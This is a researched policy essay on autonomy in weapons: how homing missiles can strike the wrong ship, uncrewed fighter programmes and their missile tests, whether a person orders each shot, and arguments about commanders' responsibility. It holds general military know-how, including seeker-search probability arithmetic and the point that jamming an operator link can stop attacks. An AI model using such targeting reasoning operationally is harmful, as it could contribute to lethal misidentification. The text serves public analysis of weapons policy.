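A missile travelling at 280 metres a second takes 400 seconds to reach a warship 112 km away. The warship can move at 15 metres a second, about 29 knots, in any direction. When the missile arrives, the ship may be anywhere within 15 × 400 = 6,000 metres of its position at launch. That circle has an area of π × 6², or about 113 square kilometres, and the missile may fail to find the ship unless the acquisition basket covers all of it.

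Suppose there is on average one other ship per 100 square kilometres. The circle covers 113 square kilometres, so the expected number inside it is 1.13. If the ships are scattered at random and independently of one another, the number in the circle follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. With *m* = 1.13, that chance is about 32%, so at least one other ship would be in the basket in roughly two attacks out of three.

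The missile would sometimes hit its intended target even when another ship was present. If the seeker were equally likely to lock on to any ship in the circle, it would lock on to the wrong one in about 40% of attacks. Real seekers follow some rule, such as locking on to the strongest echo or the first ship they detect, so the result depends on how well that rule suits the target. The strongest-echo rule is likely to work against a carrier but unlikely to work against a small missile boat next to a tanker.

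The crew and the missile's designers can improve these odds a great deal, and old information can ruin them.

| Change to the example | Area to search (sq km) | Other ships expected that fit the profile | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 1.1 | 32% |
| Flight takes 200 seconds | 28 | 0.28 | 75% |
| Crew knows the ship's course to within 30 degrees either side | 19 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Only one other ship in ten fits the profile | 113 | 0.11 | 89% |
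| Missile receives the ship's position 100 seconds before arrival | 7 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Position is already ten minutes old at launch | 707 | 7.1 | Under 0.1% |
| Five times as much traffic | 113 | 5.7 | Under 1% |

Time matters most because the area grows with the square of the flight time, so halving the time cuts the area to a quarter. For a 95% chance that no other ship is in the basket, the crew would need a position no more than about 85 seconds old when the missile arrived. If the position were the full 400 seconds old, the same chance would require sea with only one other ship in every 2,200 square kilometres. A reconnaissance drone that keeps the warship in view and passes on its position can therefore improve the attack's accuracy more than a better seeker can.

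The crew could also have the seeker search a smaller area, say the inner 3 km of the circle. That area would contain fewer other ships, but it might not contain the target. If every position in the circle were equally likely, the warship would be outside the search area three times in four, and any ship the seeker found then would be the wrong one.

At least one weapon searched in almost exactly this way. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. A crew fired it along a bearing to the target ship's estimated range. Work explains that if the missile found nothing there, it began a radar search pattern covering the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. He classes it as an autonomous weapon. The navy no longer has it in service and never used it in combat, so its history doesn't show how often it would have struck the wrong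 ship.

The arithmetic uses an average density for a whole sea, which can be badly wrong for a particular 113 square kilometres because ships keep to lanes and gather near ports. A fishing fleet may also have arrived since the last reconnaissance flight. At a 2016 meeting of experts reported in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), one speaker observed that every autonomous weapon relies on a model of its surroundings and becomes unpredictable when they change in a way its designers did not foresee. In the example, that model is the density figure, which the missile cannot check. The Pentagon's clause on homing missiles sets no minimum probability.

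### The loss of Atlantic Conveyor

In the Falklands War of 1982, a missile's seeker homed in on a ship that the pilots had not chosen. On 25 May two Argentine navy jets approached a British naval force north-east of the islands, hoping to find an aircraft carrier. The pilots picked up ships on their radar and each fired an Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, from too far away to see what they were shooting at. An air-launched Exocet flies low over the sea towards the target's predicted position and switches on a radar seeker for the last part of the flight.

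British warships detected the attack and fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false radar echoes. No missile hit a warship, but one or both struck Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had taken over to carry aircraft and stores. It had no chaff of its own. Twelve men died, and the ship later sank with most of the Chinook heavy-lift helicopters that Britain had sent to the war, so many British troops had to cross East Falkland on foot.

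The usual explanation is that the chaff drew a missile away from a warship, and its seeker then locked on to the large ship beyond, whose echo fitted its profile. This explanation is reconstructed from the movements of ships and missiles, and accounts differ on details such as the number of hits. But in every account, no Argentine officer picked out Atlantic Conveyor, and the pilots had selected a radar echo they hoped was a carrier.

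Although it was the wrong ship, a vessel bringing helicopters to a task force was very probably a legitimate military target, and Argentina gained a good deal by sinking it. But the missile did not select the ship for its military role. A neutral freighter with a similar echo in the same place would have fitted the target profile just as well, and the pilots' knowledge of the area was the only reason to think one was unlikely to be there.

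Chaff also makes the problem harder than the worked example implies, because the other ships in that example were scattered by chance. In a battle, the enemy adds false targets on purpose and tries to hide the real one, so the chance of hitting the chosen ship depends partly on what the enemy does in the last minute. Both seekers and decoys have improved since 1982. One incident cannot establish how often missiles go astray in this way, but it shows that a crew's choice before launch may not determine what the missile hits.

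### Narrower profiles, and a laser for Brimstone

Designers have responded by making profiles more specific. The Naval Strike Missile, made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg, uses an infrared camera instead of radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe how operators build a target library by turning photographs of ships into outlines and three-dimensional heat models. The seeker compares a ship's features with the library to determine its class. Before launch, the operator also sets the zones in which the missile may fly and attack, its altitude and its direction of approach.

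Kongsberg puts the probability of accidentally hitting a civilian ship at close to zero. The claim is plausible for a frigate among trawlers, but it comes from the company that sells the missile. A narrower target profile also makes the missile more likely to reject the right ship when smoke, damage or disguise changes its appearance. Even a perfect match identifies only the class of ship. Two navies may sail the same class, and a frigate looks much the same after it has surrendered.

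Britain's Brimstone applied a similar idea against land targets. The original version, designed with Cold War tank columns in mind, entered service in 2005 and used a short-wavelength radar to find armoured vehicles. Before setting the area in which the missile may attack, the crew judges whether civilians or friendly forces are likely to be inside it. The missile flies there, searches, and homes in on a vehicle that fits its target criteria. It reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings, and missiles fired together can divide up their targets to avoid hitting the same tank. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it works in this respect very much like a loitering munition, only faster.

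That design suited a war in which all armoured vehicles beyond a given line belonged to the enemy. In Afghanistan, British crews more often faced a few insurgents in an ordinary pick-up truck on a road with other traffic. Radar could not distinguish an insurgent's truck from a farmer's, and the crews' rules of engagement required a person to choose the target. In 2008 the Royal Air Force introduced a dual-mode Brimstone with a laser seeker as well as radar. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground could point a laser at one vehicle, and the missile would home in on the reflected light.

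This is a rare case of a force taking a working missile that found its own targets and adding a way for a person to choose them. It suggests that armed forces can take back a task they have given to a machine. But Britain had practical as well as legal reasons for the change, since a missile built to recognise tanks was of little use against opponents without them. The missile also kept its radar mode after the laser was added. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the laser as optional and report that without it the missile operates fully autonomously once launched.

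The same Brimstone can lock on to whatever armoured vehicle it finds or to the one truck an operator has marked with a laser. The operator can still make a bad decision, as the Kabul strike showed.

### What the surveys counted

Two research projects tried to establish how much autonomy weapons had by the mid-2010s. Neither covers systems from the past several years, and homing missiles fit awkwardly into both.

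By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had collected data on 381 military systems. 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and 11 could not be classified from the sources. They found that 154 of the 381 had some autonomy in targeting, including surveillance systems that only find targets for others.

| Use of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
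|---|---|
| Helps a human operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps an operator, but may or may not also attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for other forces from a system not known to be armed | 24 |

Most of the 49 were defences against incoming missiles and shells. People supervised these systems and switched them to automatic only when there was no time to react. SIPRI did not set out to count every autonomous weapon in the world, though its figure is often cited as if it had. It studied the main arms-producing countries through public sources, some of which it graded as unreliable, and it left out guided munitions because mapping them would have required a separate study. The total therefore excludes Harpoon, AMRAAM and Fido's successors.

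The SIPRI study discusses guided munitions separately and concludes that the vast majority use autonomy only to reach a target that people have already assigned. It names a few exceptions that can select targets, including Brimstone, the Naval Strike Missile and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile whose classification is disputed. Yet the study's summary calls loitering munitions the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously, even though a Brimstone in radar mode also does this, for a shorter time. The discrepancy probably arises because the study left missiles out of its dataset.

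Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, did include homing missiles in her study of deployed weapons systems. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that she compiled 284 systems from major manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany, the five largest arms exporters. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, give a running total of 256. The collection was still changing, so the count depends on when it was taken. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and worked with Roff, mentions Brimstone as one of the systems in the study in *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016).

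Roff checked each weapon against a list of abilities, usually recording a yes or no, and combined the results into three scores. "Self-mobility" covered movement, navigation, persistence and homing. "Self-direction" covered finding, identifying and ranking targets. "Self-determination" covered decisions to engage, setting or changing goals, and learning. Conn reports that most smart weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had much self-determination. Roff saw better target identification and communication as the main trend, and expected newer systems to receive more tasks in vaguer terms.

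Roff classes homing as a form of movement, and SIPRI also treats it under mobility. This fits a Sidewinder that is already following an aircraft when the pilot fires. Popular Science quotes Roff as defining homing as a weapon's ability to direct itself "to follow an identified target", which applies only once the target has been identified. A missile that locks on after launch must first find a target, and Roff scored that separately, under abilities such as acquiring and identifying targets.

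Her method can therefore record that a missile both homes and finds targets. But a yes or no for each ability doesn't measure how large an area the crew lets the missile search, how old the crew's information is, or how many other objects fit the profile. In the warship example, these quantities made the difference between a 93% chance of an otherwise empty basket and a chance below 0.1%. Everything except the profile can change between firings of the same missile.

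## Uncrewed fighters: what they do themselves and who gives the order to fire

Uncrewed fighters carry homing missiles, whose seekers can make the same mistakes after launch as any other homing missile's. Their software also flies the aircraft to the fight, manoeuvres it and goes through the steps of firing. In every test that makers or air forces have described in detail, a person gave the order to fire. They have disclosed much less about what that person sees and how specific the order has to be.

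Remote crews tried air combat long before anyone built an uncrewed aircraft for it. In December 2002, an American Predator over Iraq exchanged missiles with an Iraqi MiG-25. The Predator's crew fired a Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, but it reportedly homed in on the MiG's missile instead of the MiG. The MiG shot the Predator down. The Predator was a slow propeller aircraft and had little chance in that fight, whereas the uncrewed fighters now going into production are jets.

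### The two American designs

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme has two designs. General Atomics, which built the Predator, makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury. Both will fly with crewed fighters such as the F-22 and F-35, carrying extra missiles or sensors and taking risks that pilots would otherwise face. The Vengeance keeps its missiles in an internal bay, which makes it harder to detect on radar, while the Fury carries them on the outside.

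The Vengeance first flew in August 2025, and the Fury began flight tests that October. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that a Vengeance crashed in the California desert, which grounded the type for a month until May 2026.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the Air Force would not disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company will build. It expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By October it also had a target of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, ExecutiveGov reported. The production versions are called the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, without the Y that marks a prototype.

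An Air Force colonel told reporters in June that the aircraft had met their target price of a third of the price of an F-35A, which is about $28 million each. The Air Force calls them "attritable", meaning it can afford to lose some in combat, which was also the attraction of the Lightning Bug.

### Flight software and mission software

*Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) describes two layers of software in a CCA. Flight software gets the aircraft to take off, keep to a planned path and land. Condor and Global Hawk could already do this. Mission software takes a basic instruction from a pilot, such as an order to patrol an area, and works out the actions needed to follow it.

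The mission software comes closest to making targeting decisions, and sometimes a different company writes it than builds the aircraft. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software controlled a Vengeance for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands. The Air Force paired the Fury with Shield AI's Hivemind software. The company claims that Hivemind lets an aircraft respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention".

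The Air Force owns the technical standard that mission software must meet, so it can replace the software without redesigning the aircraft. Aerospace America (2026) reports that Anduril demonstrated such a swap in February. Flight software took a Fury to a test area, where Hivemind took over and ran a set of tasks. Anduril's own mission software then ran the same tasks on the same flight.

The Air Force has ordered the aircraft into production before choosing the mission software that will determine how much they do by themselves. In June it selected six possible suppliers and picked three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to start competing immediately. It plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027.

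Software had flown dogfights before either CCA existed. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, although the program knew its opponent's exact position. DARPA and the Air Force then installed similar programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at times within 2,000 feet, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. In these trials the software did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

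Tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida more closely resemble how CCAs would fight, against opponents too far away to see. The team uses the XQ-58, an uncrewed jet roughly the size of a CCA, as a stand-in. Some of the team's programs follow rules that engineers wrote, while others learned by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning. In one recent test, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s, mainly so the team could study how much work it is for a pilot to fly one aircraft while directing others.

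### Two missile firings and a flight with an F-22

Three American tests in the second half of 2026 involved the CCAs themselves.

| Test | What the person did | What the software did | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: a Fury fires an AIM-120 | Ordered the aircraft to engage a target | Received data on the target and, once ordered, fired | The target |
| October: an F-22 pilot directs a Fury | Gave broad instructions | Interpreted them, flew the manoeuvres and performed combat tasks | The combat tasks |
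| November: a Vengeance fires an AIM-120 | General Atomics gave no details | General Atomics gave no details | The target |

Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, described the July firing to Breaking Defense. He said the company's Lattice software received a target track, a running record of an object's position and movement. An operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired the missile "as instructed". The Air Force calls the target "digital", so there was no real aircraft to hit. Stassis (2026) adds in Military Times that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had no explosive warhead.

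General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the missile not only left the aircraft but "was tracking the target", and declined to give further details for security reasons. With updates from the Fury, the missile could have followed the reported position of a simulated aircraft, but its own radar would have had no aircraft to detect. The test could not show whether the seeker would select the right aircraft out of several, or whether the mission software could distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner.

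In the October flight, the F-22 pilot directed a single Fury without controlling each of its movements. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or which software was aboard. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the pilot picked out a simulated enemy or told the Fury to deal with whatever it found.

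F-22 pilots had practised with another uncrewed jet, General Atomics' MQ-20. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) describes an October 2025 flight in which the pilot sent it commands from a tablet in the cockpit. A General Atomics vice-president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons is very hard. In February 2026 another pilot used control software installed in the F-22 to make the MQ-20 fly patrols and respond to simulated threats.

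General Atomics announced the Vengeance firing on 30 November in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), which concentrates on the internal weapons bay. Stassis (2026) confirms in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital. The test is good evidence that a missile can leave the bay safely, but it adds little evidence about how the operator and the aircraft divide the work.

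### Turkey, Australia, China and Europe

Turkey and Australia have both used uncrewed fighters to shoot down target drones. In November 2025, off the Black Sea coast, Kizilelma, a jet made by the Turkish company Baykar, tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and destroyed it with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile.

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, followed on 8 December. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) reports that the aircraft destroyed an Australian-built target drone with a single AIM-120 missile. By Boeing's account, a crewed F/A-18F supplied the targeting data and the MQ-28 moved into position. An operator aboard a third aircraft, a crewed E-7A radar plane, then authorised the shot.

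Both firings are stronger evidence than the American ones that the whole sequence works, because these missiles had to find and hit a physical object. They are no better as evidence about target identification, because everyone involved already knew what the target was.

Less is known about the Chinese designs. China displayed several uncrewed jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and commentators described some of them as fighters. Its air force has also published video of the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, flying with crewed J-20 fighters. Parades and videos show that the aircraft exist and that some fly, but not what their software does or who would authorise a shot.

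European projects are mostly at an earlier stage. The German company Helsing unveiled the CA-1 Europa design in 2025 and planned its first flight for 2027. General Atomics intends to build variants of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

The software has advanced further than the airframes. In 2025, software from Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen fighter with a pilot aboard, manoeuvred against opponents beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Saab, which makes the Gripen, is developing such software for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and hopes air forces can start using it within months, according to Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026).

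### Two statements in one press release

The US Air Force's announcement of the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. Two sentences later, it quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, as saying that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

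Both statements can be true if "autonomously" refers to the decision to fire in the first and to the work that follows that decision in the second. Once the operator has given the order, the aircraft may still have to close the distance, turn towards the target, pass data to the missile and choose the moment of release. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* interprets the test as the aircraft completing the sequence after a person had authorised it. Shushnar's account also fits this interpretation.

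General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" would also cover other arrangements, because the parameters could be a target, an area, a period of time or a type of aircraft. Each of the three invented orders below sets parameters.

| Order | What the aircraft still has to do | When a person decides that this target may be attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at this aircraft now | Launch the missile | Immediately before launch |
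| Attack this aircraft once it is in range | Get into position and time the shot | Perhaps a minute or more before launch |
| Attack any enemy fighter that enters this area in the next ten minutes | Also find, identify and choose the target | Never for that particular aircraft |

The first two orders are consistent with both statements. The third is hard to reconcile with the promise that a person makes every release decision, although the Air Force could argue that the pilot made the decision in advance. An earlier US Air Force release, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, stated that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions". The July wording is stricter, because an officer can have authority over decisions without making each one.

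The US Navy has already tested instructions that name an area. In December 2025 it flew two target drones under Hivemind's control in an exercise that combined real and simulated aircraft. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes how a simulated F/A-18 directed the drones to defend certain patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". The article does not specify whether a person approved each response, so the exercise could have resembled either the second or the third order.

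### What the operator sees, and for how long

Aerospace America reports that Air Force officers at a 2026 conference described the operator's role in general terms: software can help to identify threats and recommend attacks, while the operator confirms that the target is hostile and authorises weapon release. The description does not specify what information the operator would use to confirm that the target is hostile. An operator who can examine the radar data, the target's recent movements and any reply to an electronic identification signal can check the software's conclusion independently, but has little else to go on if the display shows only a red symbol and a request to fire.

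Designers may have good reasons to keep the display simple. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that Cropsey wants decisions about what to shoot to be largely intuitive. That would help a pilot who has to act quickly, but a simpler display may leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake.

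The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one pilot will direct. Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight. The number affects how long the pilot has for each decision. As a rough example, suppose a CCA detects an approaching aircraft 100 km away and should fire before the distance falls to 55 km. If each aircraft flies towards the other at 300 metres a second, the gap closes at 600 metres a second, and the pilot has 45,000 ÷ 600 = 75 seconds to decide.

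If three CCAs each report a different target at the same moment, the pilot has an average of 25 seconds for each one. With eight CCAs, the average falls to about nine seconds, and the pilot must also fly the fighter during that time. Real engagements will vary a great deal, and a crew may receive warning from much farther away. Software can also group targets or put the most urgent first, which saves time but gives the software more influence over what the pilot considers.

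It is also unclear what the aircraft would do if it lost its link to the operator. According to the July press release, the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but that cannot be literally true while an enemy is jamming the signal. The aircraft could fly home, wait for the link to return or finish an attack that the operator had already ordered. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost communications, the original 2012 text of Directive 3000.09 allowed it to engage only targets that an operator had already selected. Under that rule, a CCA could still complete an attack already under way, even if the operator had since learned that the target was friendly.

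In October 2024 a crewed Russian fighter shot down an S-70, a large Russian uncrewed strike jet, over eastern Ukraine, apparently because the S-70's operators had lost control of it. The fighter happened to be close enough to do so.

### A technical limit or a policy

The requirement for a human order appears to be a policy that engineers have written into the software. At Eglin, Major Trent McMullen's test team requires its programs, including those that learned by trial and error, to request permission before they take a simulated shot. By then, the program has already found a target and calculated that the shot is worth taking, so it could presumably fire without permission if the team removed the requirement. In the July firing, too, the aircraft completed the rest of the sequence by itself, and another program could in principle supply the order.

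An aircraft that can fire without an order may still be bad at choosing targets. The American firings do not show that the software can recognise an enemy, and the officers at the conference acknowledged that some of their programs are "black boxes" whose decisions are hard to explain afterwards. McMullen wants to be able to question a program after a mission, as an instructor would question a pilot. These are technical reasons to keep a person involved, but the aircraft is still physically able to fire without one.

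Engineers could make the policy harder to change by, for example, building a release circuit that stays open until it receives a coded signal from the operator. The Air Force's announcements about the CCA tests do not mention such a lock. The lock would also have to reject false signals. The officers at the conference named faked communications as a risk, and a rule that only a person may order a shot gives little protection if an enemy can imitate that person's message.

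Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage the aircraft for Air Combat Command, told the conference that Directive 3000.09 requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. The directive is less strict than he said, because it lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets. The Air Force's promise about CCAs is therefore stricter than the Pentagon's general policy. The Air Force could withdraw the promise, but a CCA that chose its own targets would normally still need review by senior officials.

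The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a change of this kind across the armed forces. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV also carried, the passage about AI initiating actions is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast rather than an order to build such systems. The document acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

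The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which matches the Air Force's account of the CCA. But jamming gives the Air Force a practical reason to reconsider its promise. If a CCA needs a new order for every shot, an enemy can stop it from attacking more targets by jamming its link, without having to shoot it down.

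## The view that uncrewed fighters continue an accepted practice

Several people who helped shape American policy would see no break with the past if the US Air Force withdrew its promise that a person makes every decision to fire. In their view, commanders since the 1940s have launched weapons that complete an attack on their own. Those commanders remained responsible because they knew what the weapon did and chose when and where to use it. An uncrewed fighter used under the same discipline would carry out more of the attack by itself, but a person would still have decided to use force and would answer for the result.

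### Weapons that complete an attack alone

Work traces the practice from the Fido torpedo of 1943 to the CBU-105, a bomb whose 40 small munitions each find a vehicle to attack. He concludes that American forces "long ago gave weapons their proxy to select and engage targets", especially targets out of sight.

The missile is only part of the automation in a modern air fight. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the possible target, usually from radar data, and the pilot has no picture of it. The pilot considers the target's altitude, its speed, any electronic identification signal and the wider situation, then decides whether to attack. If the missile locks on after launch, it has to find the aircraft itself, and the pilot can't call it back. Pilots of crewed fighters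 therefore already rely on a computer to identify possible targets and on a missile to finish the attack out of sight.

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that operated or were developing defences with an automatic mode against incoming missiles or shells. One such defence is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the gun but can switch it to automatic when too many threats arrive at once. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, sees human judgement in both the commander's decision to authorise the gun and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic.

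These examples show that armed forces use such weapons and want to keep them. Whether the practice extends to an uncrewed fighter depends on what made it acceptable, and Scharre and Horowitz give fairly restrictive reasons. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, flies at most 90 km at more than 1,200 km an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy attacks the same kind of target but can fly 500 km at 185 km an hour, which takes 2.7 hours. A crew that fired a HARM without a particular radar in mind would probably waste it, whereas the Harpy has time to search for one.

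A homing missile's short flight helps limit it to a target that a person has chosen. An uncrewed fighter can stay in the air much longer than the missiles it carries, so orders and software would have to limit it to such targets.

When Scharre and Horowitz wrote, the automatic defences were also limited to protecting bases and vehicles with people in them, and their operators were close enough to shut them down by hand. Even so, Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense. An uncrewed fighter on the attack could be far from anyone able to shut it down by hand.

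Scharre and Horowitz call launching a weapon to search a wide area for a general class of target "a very different decision" from firing a homing missile at a chosen target. Their paper is good evidence for continuity if a pilot picks out each aircraft that an uncrewed fighter attacks, but much weaker evidence if the pilot only gives the fighter an area to clear.

After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small loitering munition for finding mobile missile launchers, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders rejected it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, particularly as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would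 have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

Work cites LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon is careful. The case also shows that 50 years of homing weapons had not settled whether a weapon could search widely for its own target. The size of the search area can't fully explain the caution over LOCAAS, because its 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) is not much more than the 113 square kilometres in the earlier warship example. In that example, the crew had at least located a particular ship before firing.

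### What the commander answers for

Work's account of how a person stays responsible for a weapon acting alone takes the form of seven principles, which he proposed in 2021 as an addition to Pentagon policy. In condensed form, they are:

1. A responsible chain of human command sets the objectives, rules and limits for every use of these weapons.
2. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and this includes activating a weapon that selects its own targets.
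3. People can't transfer their responsibility for the use of force, or their duties under the law of war, to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person has begun the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorised limits that include area and time.
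6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Having a person in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

Work gives practical reasons for letting weapons finish an attack without oversight. The munitions from a CBU-105 strike within seconds of release, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. He argues that requiring such supervision could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which also cannot be called off and which kill more civilians.

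This reasoning applies only partly to a fighter. In the earlier air-combat example, the pilot had about 75 seconds to decide on a single target, which is enough time to approve or refuse a shot if the radio link works. Supervision becomes impractical in the way Work describes only if an enemy jams the link or the pilot has to direct many aircraft at once.

American papers in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons make similar points. One from August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, argues that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The primer adds that people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they do not control it by hand. Another paper, from March 2018, argues that automated targeting "can allow weapons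 to strike military objectives more accurately" and with less risk to civilians.

The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" for a related reason. Horowitz says the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. Scharre and Horowitz made the same objection to standards proposed by a group of scientists and other academics who campaign against autonomous weapons. They wrote that those standards, applied strictly, would ban weapons that armies have used since the catapult.

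This is a strong objection to any rule that requires a person to be able to stop an attack at every moment. But a rule could require a person to choose each target, or each specific group of targets, before the weapon is launched. That rule would allow most uses of homing missiles but prohibit an uncrewed fighter told to attack whatever it found. Those who hold the continuity view would need a separate argument against it.

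Work's fourth principle may be harder to satisfy with a fighter than with a missile. A missile crew trains with one seeker, which follows fixed rules. Anduril's Fury has already switched from one company's mission software to another's during a flight, and Air Force officers have admitted that they can't always explain their test programs' decisions. A commander might know the aircraft well but know little about the software version aboard that day. Good testing would help if it covered each version in conditions like those of the mission.

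The Pentagon's forecasts may also conflict with the principles. Work reserves the decision to begin an attack for people, but in the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. The two are compatible if "actions" means tasks such as moving a sensor, but not if it includes starting an attack. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which summarizes the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, calls for "clear lines of accountability" within the chain of command. Such lines would identify the officer accountable for an attack, even if that officer did not begin it.

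### From the missile to the fighter

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman explained why the shift to autonomous weapons might be gradual. They expected engineers to automate one function at a time. An uncrewed aircraft would first get software to fly it. Once the aircraft could manoeuvre faster than a remote operator could react, its weapons would need software that could keep up. The operator would go from approving each action to supervising, and would then intervene less and less.

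Anderson and Waxman doubted that a ban could work under these conditions, because it would be hard to say which improvement had turned a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. They wanted governments to apply the existing law of war from the design stage and develop common standards as the technology matured.

Horowitz also argues from missiles to fighters, using three examples. The first is the AIM-120, which a person launches and which then finds its target with its own radar. The second is an imagined missile that recognises its target with AI and that no one can call back. He thinks it differs from the AIM-120 only in its smarter seeker. The third is an imagined second generation of CCAs with authority to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. In this scenario, the software has passed the Pentagon's tests, and a commander has authorised both the use of force and the mission. The aircraft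 fire when they identify a bomber, and the commander is accountable.

Horowitz admits that this last case is harder. The fighter has considerably more freedom. If its radar can detect aircraft up to 100 km away across a 120-degree sector, it covers a third of a circle, or π × 100² ÷ 3, which is about 10,500 square kilometres. That is more than 90 times the area in the warship example, and it moves with the aircraft. A commander can reduce it by confining the mission to a small area and a short period. Without such limits, the weapon might find so much more that the difference starts to look like one of kind, even if engineers reached it through small improvements.

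Horowitz finds autonomous attacks on ships and aircraft easier to justify than attacks on individual people, because software can identify large machines more accurately and their surroundings are often less cluttered. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight. Bombers are a favourable example for his argument, but many are about the size of an airliner, and flight MH17 may have been destroyed because a crew misread radar. A commander could exclude known air routes, but the autonomous aircraft would still need a reliable way to recognise an airliner that had left its route.

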